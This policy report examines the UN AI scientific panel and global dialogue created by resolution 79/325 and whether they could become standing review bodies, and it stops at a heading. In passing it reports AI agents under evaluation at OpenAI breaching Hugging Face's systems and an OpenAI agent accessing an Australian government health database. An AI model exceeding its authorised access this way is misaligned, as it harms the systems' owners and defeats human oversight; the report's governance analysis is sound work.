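# The UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI: can they become standing review bodies?

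## What the General Assembly created and what the bodies may do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) are two United Nations bodies that deal with non-military AI. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created both on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The Panel's 40 experts report once a year on the state of the science. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI.

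Neither the panel nor the dialogue can give orders to a state or a company. Observers disagree about whether the two can still grow into standing institutions that examine what states and developers do and help to settle concerns between them. Any answer has to start from their mandate, a four-page text from which negotiators dropped several stronger ideas.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

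The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts convened by the UN Secretary-General in October 2023, proposed both bodies in its final report, published on 19 September 2024. Only seven member states took part in all seven of the prominent international initiatives on AI governance, and 118 took part in none, according to the United Nations' summary, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). The advisers made seven recommendations, none of which was for an inspectorate. The first was a scientific panel that would publish annual reports and extra reports on emerging risks, and the second was a policy dialogue at the UN. The other five concerned technical standards, training, funding, data and a small UN office.

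Three days later member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. In it they committed to establish the Panel and to start the Dialogue "in the margins" of existing UN meetings. They left almost everything else about the two bodies, including their size, appointment, reports and powers, to a separate negotiation co-facilitated by Costa Rica and Spain. They also agreed to hold a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

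The United Nations' official calendar, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, begins with a consultation on 17 January 2025. The co-facilitators issued a paper of possible elements on 28 February, a first full text (the "zero draft") on 19 March, and revisions on 15 May, 4 June, 24 June and 17 July. Delegations went through the zero draft in five readings. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

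Adoption without a vote means that no delegation wanted to stop the text, but delegations could still want different things from it. On the same morning, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a recorded vote on an unrelated resolution and cast the only vote against it. No delegation demanded a vote on the AI text. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, warned that the bloc's "considerable flexibility" did not mean it had given up its priorities, chiefly help with building AI capacity. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the presence of non-governmental participants in the Dialogue. In the UN's account, neither speech asked for a body that would examine anyone's conduct.

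### What the Panel may do

The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years under paragraph 1 of the resolution, and paragraphs 2 and 3 add rules on conflicts of interest and selection. The members' main task is to issue scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and they may add thematic briefs, short reports on one subject, when they think it necessary. They elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs. They may also form working groups and consult outside experts informally. They present the annual report at the Dialogue, and the Co-Chairs update the Assembly and hear delegations' views up to twice a year.

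Because the Panel synthesises existing research, its members depend on what laboratories, universities and governments choose to disclose. The resolution gives them no right to test a model, see a developer's internal records or get an answer from a ministry. The word "non-prescriptive" also bars the Panel from advising governments on which policies to adopt. IPS News reported that when the Co-Chairs presented the Panel's first report to journalists on 1 July 2026, they emphasised that it contained no policy recommendations.

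The Panel's members choose the subject and timing of the thematic briefs, and they need no government's permission. UN staff provide the secretariat but do not direct the scientific work, and the United Nations' *FAQ* says the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The first brief appeared on 21 September 2026. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced an assessment of an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The Panel has therefore taken up a specific incident, although its mandate is to summarise research.

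In February 2025 the co-facilitators listed three further tasks for the panel in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025): scanning the horizon for future developments, offering "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies", and initiating research on gaps in capacity. The final resolution includes none of them. The zero draft also had a different structure. According to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, from the civil society digital policy project CADE, the Secretary-General would have appointed a 20-member Expert Committee to run the work, and the Assembly would have elected a 40-member Advisory Committee to contribute to it.

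The first revision, on 15 May, merged the two committees into a single panel of 40 and proposed a "Plenary on AI", a permanent offshoot of the General Assembly. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, governments would have met in the Plenary twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. They would also have elected half of the committee that chose the Panel's members, and set the time and place of the next Dialogue.

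Less than three weeks later, in the second revision (the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*), the co-facilitators replaced the Plenary with a single yearly exchange between the Panel and the Assembly. They also inserted the word "non-prescriptive". The third revision raised the number of exchanges to "up to twice per year". These exchanges are all that remains of the Plenary. The Assembly used the provision on 19 June 2026, when delegations met for the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

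Deleting the Plenary probably hurt the prospects for a standing review body more than any other deletion. Review needs a group of governments that meets on a fixed schedule and regards the process as its own, and the Plenary would have been one. But its members would have discussed the Panel's work rather than each other's behaviour, so the drafters would still have had to add the review itself.

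UN officials now describe the Panel in stronger terms than the negotiators did. In its FAQ, the United Nations calls the Panel an "early-warning system", a function that the drafters had removed, and a "standing United Nations mechanism". The latter description is hard to reconcile with paragraph 12 of the resolution, under which the Assembly will decide in 2027 whether the terms of reference continue.

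### What the Dialogue may do

Paragraph 4 establishes the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". It lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity between countries;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance;
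- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

Under paragraph 5, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The programme consists of a plenary meeting with a segment for senior government figures, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. Paragraph 6 fixes the first two venues. Under paragraph 7, the president of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each Dialogue, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

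Governments do not negotiate the Co-Chairs' summary. This reduces its political weight, according to *UN AI Governance*, a guide by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that works on digital policy. An advantage is that no delegation can strike out a sentence it dislikes. The first summary was 18 pages long, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis by the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University.

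Time is the tighter constraint. The first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Giving each of those states five minutes to speak would take about fourteen hours, without counting companies, scientists or campaigners. A meeting that large suits prepared statements, but one government could hardly use it to question another in detail about a particular model or accident.

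The Dialogue also lost some of its links with the Panel during the talks. The elements paper would have let participants suggest subjects for the Panel to assess, and under the first revision the Co-Chairs would have passed these suggestions on. Under the resolution, information goes only from the Panel to the Dialogue, and governments can formally send their views to the Panel only through the exchanges with the Assembly.

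What governments should agree in writing was harder to settle, and the answer changed with every revision:

- In the first revision, the Co-Chairs would hold informal consultations on a declaration on AI governance, for the Assembly to adopt, whenever the Dialogue met in New York.
- In the second, governments would merely include "a substantive chapter on AI governance" in the 2027 review of the Compact.
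- In the United Nations' third revision, they would prepare a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance before that review.
- In the United Nations' fourth revision, they would negotiate a declaration that companies and other non-governmental participants could endorse.

Paragraph 8 of the final text replaces the fourth revision's "negotiations" with "consultations" and drops the declaration. It instructs the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to seek "common understandings on priority areas" from governments, as an input to the 2027 review. These understandings are weaker in form than a declaration. But the fourth revision had assigned the job to the people running the Compact review, and the final text gives it to the Dialogue's own Co-Chairs. It is the Dialogue's only task beyond discussion.

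Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (17 June 2025) reported that the Group of 77 and China would not support the second revision and wanted arrangements that put developing countries' needs first. A week later, the third revision contained a much longer entry on capacity gaps, covering access to AI applications, computing power and skills, and a new paragraph on capacity-building across the UN system. This looks like a concession, though the drafts do not record who asked for what. Global Partners Digital itself wanted explicit links to the UN's procedures for holding states to account on human rights, which the final text lacks. It also shared some governments' reluctance about a formal intergovernmental text, and wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes that only states had negotiated.

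### The limit to non-military AI

The exclusion of military AI goes back to the Compact, whose commitments apply "in the non-military domain". According to the German Friedrich Naumann Foundation, states also clashed over the military use of technology before the Compact's adoption. The second revision of the Compact named international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, among the foundations of digital cooperation, but the adopted version leaves it out.

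During the negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue, successive drafts tightened the limit over six weeks. The second revision repeated the Compact's phrase in its preamble, but only to describe that agreement. The third applied the phrase to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, which are "limited to the non-military domain", and the Assembly kept that wording.

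The sentence is in the preamble and does not define military AI. This leaves much unclear, because the same model can write code for a hospital and for an army. Global Partners Digital warned in June 2025 that the limit could exclude many such dual-use systems. A wide reading would exclude anything with a military use, including most advanced models. On a narrow reading, the two bodies must avoid only AI that armed forces build or use, and can study a commercial model's hacking ability like any other risk.

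The Panel has so far followed the narrow reading. Its preliminary report includes security among its seven domains, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and the Panel suggested in its first thematic brief that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The limit has therefore proved workable for an assessment body. It would be more restrictive for a body that handled complaints between states, because a government's concerns about a rival's AI will often involve weapons, espionage or cyberattacks. Governments have to raise those concerns elsewhere. The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

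### Five functions, from exchange to verification

International bodies differ in how closely they examine what their members do. Five functions, ordered from least to most intrusive, help classify the Panel and the Dialogue.

| Function | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | Parties discuss a subject, and nobody has to answer for anything | The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy |
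| Assessment | Experts summarise and weigh evidence without judging whether a state or company kept a promise | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Consultation | Through a standing routine, parties raise concerns about conduct, ask for clarification and try to settle the matter | The Standing Consultative Commission, where the United States and the Soviet Union discussed compliance with their arms control agreements from the 1970s |
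| Review | A body regularly examines whether states or developers have done what they agreed to do | The Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine the human rights record of every UN member in turn |
| Verification | Someone checks conduct against independent data or by inspection, and not only against a party's own account | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check states' declarations of nuclear material |

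Proposals for AI institutions range from assessment to verification. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that scholars have proposed both the IPCC and the IAEA as models, and cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 proposals for global AI bodies. The two models place very different demands on governments. Assessment requires experts and published evidence. Consultation requires a party willing to reply, review requires commitments specific enough to check, and verification requires access to places or data that their owners would rather keep closed.

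One function does not automatically lead to the next, and a body that does assessment well may continue to do only that. For example, the Universal Periodic Review has no inspectors, and the two superpowers consulted for years without a scientific panel to advise them.

Under their written powers, the Dialogue is a forum for exchanging views and the Panel is an assessment body. The UN interprets their roles the same way in its FAQ, which states that the Dialogue is "not a regulatory or enforcement body" and that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

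The resolution comes closest to consultation in paragraph 1(d), on the Panel's exchanges with the Assembly. Governments can question the Co-Chairs, who must answer about their own work, but no state has to explain its conduct. The Compact provides for something like review, since governments promised to "assess progress against its objectives" in 2027 on the basis of a report by the Secretary-General. However, the Assembly carries out that assessment, which covers collective progress on a broad digital agenda and does not examine each state or developer separately. Neither the resolution nor any draft from the second revision onwards contains anything on verification.

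Still, the resolution contains few prohibitions. A delegate may criticise another country's AI policy at the Dialogue, and the Panel may write a brief about safety practices at a named developer. But nobody has a duty to reply, and there is no list of promises to measure a reply against. The Assembly could create a review procedure by passing another resolution, as it did in 2006 when it set up the Universal Periodic Review. Such a resolution cannot compel states to cooperate, so the review would depend on governments' willingness to submit to it.

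Hands-on testing of advanced models takes place outside this structure. Since 2024, several governments have linked their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test these models and study their risks, in a network. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* uses its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Resolution 79/325 gives the network no role.

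### Timeline to September 2027

- 22 September 2024: Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact and commit themselves to both bodies.
- 17 January 2025: Negotiations on the terms of reference begin.
- 26 August 2025: The Assembly adopts resolution 79/325.
- 25 September 2025: The UN formally launches the Dialogue in New York and opens the call for Panel candidates.
- February 2026: The Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members.
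- 3 March 2026: The Panel meets for the first time and, as the United Nations' FAQ records, elects as Co-Chairs the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.
- 19 June 2026: The Assembly hears a briefing on the Panel's work.
- 1 July 2026: The Panel releases its preliminary report, four months after its first meeting.
- 6–7 July 2026: The first Dialogue takes place in Geneva under the Co-Chairs Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia.
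- 8 September 2026: López and Tammsaar release their summary.
- 21 September 2026: The Panel publishes its first thematic brief.
- 16 October 2026: The Assembly's president appoints the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, Cha Ji-hoon and Mutryce Agatha Williams, to lead the second Dialogue, as reported in The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).
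- 3–4 May 2027: The second Dialogue meets in New York.
- September 2027: Governments hold the high-level review of the Compact, on the schedule given in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), and may decide whether the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

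## The case that the UN bodies can grow into standing institutions

Supporters of a larger role for the Panel and the Dialogue see the current mandate as a first stage. Both bodies already exist, follow a fixed calendar and draw on every region, so governments could give them new tasks one at a time without creating a new agency. When the first Dialogue opened, Co-Chair Egriselda López called Geneva "a point of departure". Her colleague Rein Tammsaar hoped for "a sort of San Francisco moment for AI", referring to the 1945 conference that adopted the UN Charter. Both remarks are in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) call the Dialogue a rare opportunity because other avenues for cooperation are shrinking fast.

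### Three proposals for growth

The most detailed plan appeared six months before the Geneva meeting. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed that governments use the first two Dialogues to write a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". They argue that cooperation on climate, migration and health advanced only when governments gathered scattered initiatives into a single agreement with annexes. Their Roadmap would have six annexes under three headings:

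- Risks: a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and a declaration on AI and the integrity of information.
- Rewards: a scheme for access to computing power, data and skills, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI.
- Rules: a mechanism to make national regulations compatible, and a paper on long-term institutions, with an AI governance council as one option.

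The annex on frontier models is the most relevant to review. The Panel and national regulators would develop a common test for these models, with shared risk categories, thresholds for disclosure and minimum requirements for transparency. Camelli and de Mooij point out that many states cannot test models at all and that no global mechanism assesses risks that cross borders. Governments could also later use a common test as a standard for judging a developer's conduct.

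The work would take 24 months. Governments would spend six months agreeing on the scope, a year in thematic roundtables that draw on the Panel's material, and six months negotiating a text for the General Assembly. A light secretariat would keep the process going. To reassure reluctant states, the first version would contain "frameworks rather than binding obligations", with a "light successor mechanism" to continue the work.

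Camelli and de Mooij write that the Panel "collects and validates safety data, defines evaluation protocols" and recommends benchmarks, but these tasks are not in its mandate. The Panel could summarise what is known about testing methods, but unless the Assembly widened its mandate, another body would have to write the protocols. Their plan calls for independent audits of the AI that governments use, but no annex assigns a body to review whether a particular state or developer follows the framework.

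Governments have not kept to the proposed schedule either. Camelli and de Mooij wanted the first Dialogue to confirm the three headings and six annexes. The organisers arranged it around four thematic clusters instead, and the Co-Chairs wrote afterwards that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported in November 2026.

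UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a shorter but politically weightier proposal in his opening speech in Geneva. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". He argued that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, safety protections follow the technology wherever it is used, while incompatible rules raise costs and protect no one. He noted that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers to account. He wanted the Dialogue "to become the place where global participation leads to global action".

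Guterres spoke of verifying risks but did not say who would do it. Verifying a risk means finding out whether an AI system is dangerous, which a competent laboratory can do without any agreement between states. Verifying conduct, however, requires a promise to check it against. Governments could link the two by, for example, promising that no developer on their territory would release a model that failed an agreed test.

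Two smaller initiatives in the same speech may be easier to monitor. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system children can access, keep it from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human support. He also asked every major AI company to publish its carbon, water and land footprint. An outsider could check both each year with far less technical access than a frontier evaluation requires. According to the Center on International Cooperation, child protection also stood out among the themes the first Co-Chairs recorded.

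*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) goes much further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the study for the World Internet Conference, which published it in November 2025. It reappeared as a preprint in November 2026. Most of the other contributors come from Chinese institutions and companies, including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

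One proposal is a global platform under a General Assembly mandate, with "necessary implementation and oversight authority". It is modeled partly on the peer review system of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in which governments report on their civilian nuclear plants and other parties question the reports. The platform would regularly and publicly assess whether countries keep their AI commitments, and the results would affect their reputations. It would also have procedures for mediating disputes and for coordinating the suspension of hazardous research in an emergency. Experts would handle routine risks, while ministers or heads of government would take up those that threaten whole systems.

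This design covers every function from assessment to verification, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh are candid about its legal basis. They expect states to take on compliance obligations gradually, through instruments such as international conventions. The nuclear precedent supports that expectation, since governments accepted the duty to report when they joined the treaty. But the study barely explains why a government with leading AI companies would let others help decide when research must stop. The list of contributors shows that compliance review is an acceptable subject among Chinese experts and firms, but it does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

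### How a forum could gain new functions

All three proposals describe an end state, and their supporters rely on four processes to reach it. These processes are easy to confuse but depend on different conditions.

#### Repeated meetings create expectations

A government that announces a measure in May 2027 knows that delegations will meet again in 2028 and may ask what became of it. Guterres used the schedule this way when he said governments should be able to show by the New York meeting that the work begun in Geneva was making AI safer and fairer. In the safety session the next day, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, suggested that each Dialogue measure progress against a shared baseline of good practice (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*, transcript).

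Expectations can build up only if someone records what each participant promised and the programme leaves time for follow-up questions. No such record exists, and the Co-Chairs change every year. In the safety session, each panellist had three minutes, and the organisers warned speakers from the floor that their microphones would switch off when their time ran out. Under these conditions, a minister can repeat last year's speech with little risk. The Center on International Cooperation therefore hopes for more from smaller groups, which can work more slowly in the months between meetings.

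#### Shared evidence narrows disputes

Guterres introduced the Panel's preliminary report by saying, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand", according to a press release quoted by Xinhua. The reasoning is that governments will have less to argue about if they all start from the same account of what AI systems can do.

Better evidence about AI can help settle arguments only when they are over facts. If two governments disagree about whether a model can help an amateur break into a power grid, a well-designed test could settle it. But better evidence may not help at all if they disagree about whether one of them should sell advanced chips to the other, because that argument is about power and money.

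Both sides must also trust the scientists. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies depend on a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence. He thinks this balance held on climate change and biodiversity and spurred collective action, but that institutions "lose authority and wither" when it fails.

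The Panel warned in July that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Much of the evidence also comes from interested parties. One Panel member told the safety session that the Panel had documented 40 governance models and sets of ethical guidelines. She said that these have rarely been tested, and that where tests exist, the companies that develop the systems run them. A shared evidence base of this kind is valuable because it can show governments what they do not know, but it will seldom settle an argument about a particular company.

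#### Small tasks build staff and habits

An office that collects written submissions, keeps a list of contacts and prepares a yearly document learns things that no single delegation knows, and can then take on a slightly harder task. Camelli and de Mooij's light secretariat would work this way. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the first Co-Chairs have spoken of turning the Dialogue's momentum into institutional follow-through.

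Standing bodies need permanent staff, however, and money to pay them. Paragraph 10 of the resolution requires the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources", and paragraph 11 invites voluntary contributions. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, support the new bodies but call predictable funding a precondition for trust. They reported that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which has a central role in supporting both, had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on donations. They also warned that technology companies could turn donations into political influence. That danger would grow if the bodies began reviewing those companies, because a reviewer that depended on their money would have little credibility.

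The tasks should also resemble the review work that the bodies are meant to take on later. Staff who compile incident reports learn to notice when a report is missing or vague. They would learn much less about review from years of booking speakers and summarising speeches.

#### Universal membership gives legitimacy

Camelli and de Mooij describe the UN's advantage as "legitimacy through inclusion and universality". They concede that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN can bring all governments together with the companies that build AI and the people it affects. Guterres made the same point in Geneva when he said, "For the first time, every country has a seat". A state can dismiss criticism from a group of rivals more easily than criticism from a body it belongs to and whose rules it helped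 write.

According to the Center on International Cooperation, the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement harder, and 193 states may settle on the lowest common denominator. Their priorities also differ. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which reproduces part of the Co-Chairs' summary, lists AI's promise for development and the gaps in computing power, skills and institutions as the first two areas of emerging convergence. A government without a data centre has reason to care more about access than about reviewing frontier developers.

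More seriously, legitimacy has to matter to the few who build the systems. The Costa Rican co-chair of the safety session said that institutions in the United States and China had produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. The two countries also held about 90 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. If either country ignores the process, the approval of the other 192 members will not get reviewers into its laboratories. Universal membership could still help indirectly, through a bargain in which developing countries get access and training and developers' home states get one set of rules instead of dozens. The NYU Roadmap, which combines risks, rewards and rules in one package, leaves room for such a bargain.

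### From one incident to a yearly review

A hypothetical case shows how these processes could combine and where their authority would end. It assumes that the Assembly lets both bodies continue after the 2027 review.

1. **An incident, January 2028.** A company sells hospitals in 30 countries an AI agent that manages drug supplies. After an update the agent places false orders, and pharmacies in four countries run short for a week. The company withdraws the update and publishes a two-page explanation.

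2. **A Panel brief, April 2028.** The Panel takes up the case on its own initiative, as it did with the Hugging Face incident. Members compare the company's explanation with what hospitals, regulators and researchers have published, and they consider which other products could fail in the same way. They cannot demand the agent's logs. If the company and its home government publish little, the brief will be thin.

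3. **A session at the Dialogue, mid-2028.** The Co-Chairs set aside a morning for the case, which they may do under the present rules. The four affected governments describe the damage and put questions to the company and its home state. Either may answer, and either may stay away. If the home state does answer, the meeting has performed a consultation once, though without any routine that would make it happen again.

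4. **An agreed reporting format, 2029.** Governments settle on what a report should contain: the system and version involved, the harm, the countries affected, how someone noticed the problem and what the developer changed. States that want to use the format can start at once, since nobody needs the UN's permission to publish a report.

5. **Yearly examination of the reports, from 2030.** Governments submit reports each year, and a designated group compares them with other evidence, asks questions and publishes the answers. This step needs new authority from governments.

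The fourth step has more support than the other steps might suggest. In Geneva, Costa Rica said countries should make their incident reporting, among other things, compatible before the 2027 Dialogue. Latvia asked for minimum compatibility in incident reporting, including for incidents in which someone corrupts training data. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates said that if an AI system fails in one country, there is no guarantee that regulators elsewhere will learn from it before the same failure happens again.

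Agreeing on definitions will take longer than agreeing on the aim. The same adviser said that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". A speaker from the technology company Infosys described a failed attempt to match rules automatically. He said that transparency in one international standard means that a developer can explain the model, while under the European Union's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. A reporting format has to resolve such differences in each field.

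The instruction to seek common understandings covers only the second Dialogue, so the Co-Chairs in 2029 would need a new instruction from the Assembly. Supporters of review therefore have a reason to put incident reporting on the agenda for May 2027, before any serious accident makes the subject more sensitive.

The boundary between the fourth and fifth steps is less sharp than it looks. Once governments publish reports, the Panel could treat them as existing material, count the incidents by type and describe trends within its present mandate. It would exceed that mandate if it asked a named government why its report was late, or judged that a company had broken a promise. To authorise such questions, the Assembly would have to decide who reports, who examines, what becomes public and who pays. A binding duty would still require a treaty, and companies would have to report only where national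 law required it.

The path is also slow. More than two years pass between the accident and the first examination, and the terms of the Panel's first members end before that examination takes place. Mishra and Manger called the wait of less than a year for the first Dialogue "an eternity in AI timelines". Governments could save some months by questioning the Panel's Co-Chairs at one of their exchanges with the Assembly instead of waiting for the next Dialogue. They could save far more time by agreeing on the format in advance.

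With expectations, evidence and trained staff, the bodies could plausibly complete the first four steps. The fifth depends on whether the governments whose companies build the most capable systems decide it is worth answering questions about their own developers in exchange for the right to ask about everyone else's. A serious accident abroad with effects at home, for example, could persuade them that it is.

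## The case that they will, or should, remain places for reports and discussion

The government with the largest AI industry has told the UN that it does not want an international body to govern AI. Many analysts who would welcome a stronger body expect the Panel and the Dialogue to stay as they are because governments have promised nothing there that anyone could check. Some people who run or support the two bodies want them to stay modest because they think restraint makes the bodies more useful.

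No single reform would satisfy all of these critics. For example, a treaty with precise duties would address the analysts' criticism, but the United States wants to prevent such a treaty.

### The American objection

On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation). According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he also said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He instead invited allies to share in the benefits of American technology. A day earlier, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

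The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace had already called the Panel "a significant overreach" by the UN in February, when the Assembly appointed its members, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Kratsios explained his reasons more fully that month in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI governance must be local because it should serve the particular needs of particular people. He favoured rules for specific uses and sectors, built by updating existing law. He named the Dialogue among forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear", and warned that fear could hold back AI, as he thought it had held back nuclear power for decades. In his view, a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competitors, keeps developing countries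 out of the AI economy and gives bureaucracies an excuse to centralise power. He urged governments to stay out of efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

That last phrase leaves no acceptable form for a UN body, since a weak one would be pointless and a strong one illegitimate. But consultation falls between the two. A government that answers questions about an accident does more than attend a ceremony, and it still has full power to decide what its companies may do. Kratsios's objection is stronger against a global regulator, which resolution 79/325 does not create.

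His warning about drift is harder to answer, because supporters of the UN bodies hope for much the same thing. They expect repeated meetings and small tasks to build an authority that governments did not grant at the start. A government that opposes that authority has good reason to object to the early meetings and tasks. The United States has some protection, since the Assembly would have to approve a real review function and could not compel it to take part. But the United States can lose votes there, as it did by 117 to 2 over the Panel's membership, and foreign regulators and buyers could adopt a UN standard that Washington never accepted. American companies would then have to meet that standard to sell abroad.

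The claim that governance must be local applies to some problems better than others. A country can decide for itself how its schools and courts use AI. But the Center on International Cooperation reported that, on the day Kratsios spoke to the Council, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can outlaw such intrusions, but its regulators cannot easily find out how an American company tested the agent without help from the company or the US government.

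US officials do not rule out all international cooperation on AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He also said it was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but had made no final decision. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) also notes that the administration's AI Action Plan supported joint work among "likeminded nations". Washington may therefore share information about specific harms with partners it chooses, but it does not want a universal body to gain authority over AI.

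The American tone was milder in Geneva. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). She also called for industry to be a full partner in setting standards, because companies often understand the scope of AI development better than governments do (Richardson, 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*).

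Many governments share at least the interest in adoption. In the consultations before Geneva, Tanner and colleagues write, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Deferring to industry is harder, because its leaders disagree. At the same Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common international standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for systems that let states evaluate and verify what frontier models can do. Earlier that month, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had called Amodei's fears overblown, Roytburg reports.

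### The argument that there is nothing to review

Doubts about the bodies' power are common even among people who want more cooperation. On 23 July 2026 the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of off-the-record policy discussions, reviewed the summer's summits. Several participants were somewhat hopeful about the Geneva meeting. Others said that the talks had stayed "abstract and high-level" and that the way forward was unclear, according to Tanner and colleagues. Participants expected little of substance from the Assembly that autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

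Aneja and Gupta make the related criticism that the Dialogue and the Panel's report acknowledged corporate responsibility and possible government misuse of AI, but seldom identified who was responsible for particular harms. They also observe that the use of AI in warfare and domestic surveillance was largely missing from the Dialogue. The limit to non-military AI explains only part of this. Police scanning faces in a railway station, for example, is not a military use of AI, so governments could have discussed it.

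Critics can argue from such observations that the two bodies have nothing to review. Review means comparing conduct with a commitment, and no state has accepted a commitment on AI in either body that is specific enough for such a comparison. That would still be true if the Assembly gave the bodies larger budgets and more meeting days.

The argument describes the present accurately. The Global Digital Compact contains promises, but most are too general to support a finding that a particular government broke them. The argument is weaker as a prediction, because commitments do not have to be treaty obligations, and governments or companies can make them outside the Dialogue. The Universal Periodic Review, for example, relies partly on voluntary pledges by the state under review.

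### Reviewing promises without a treaty

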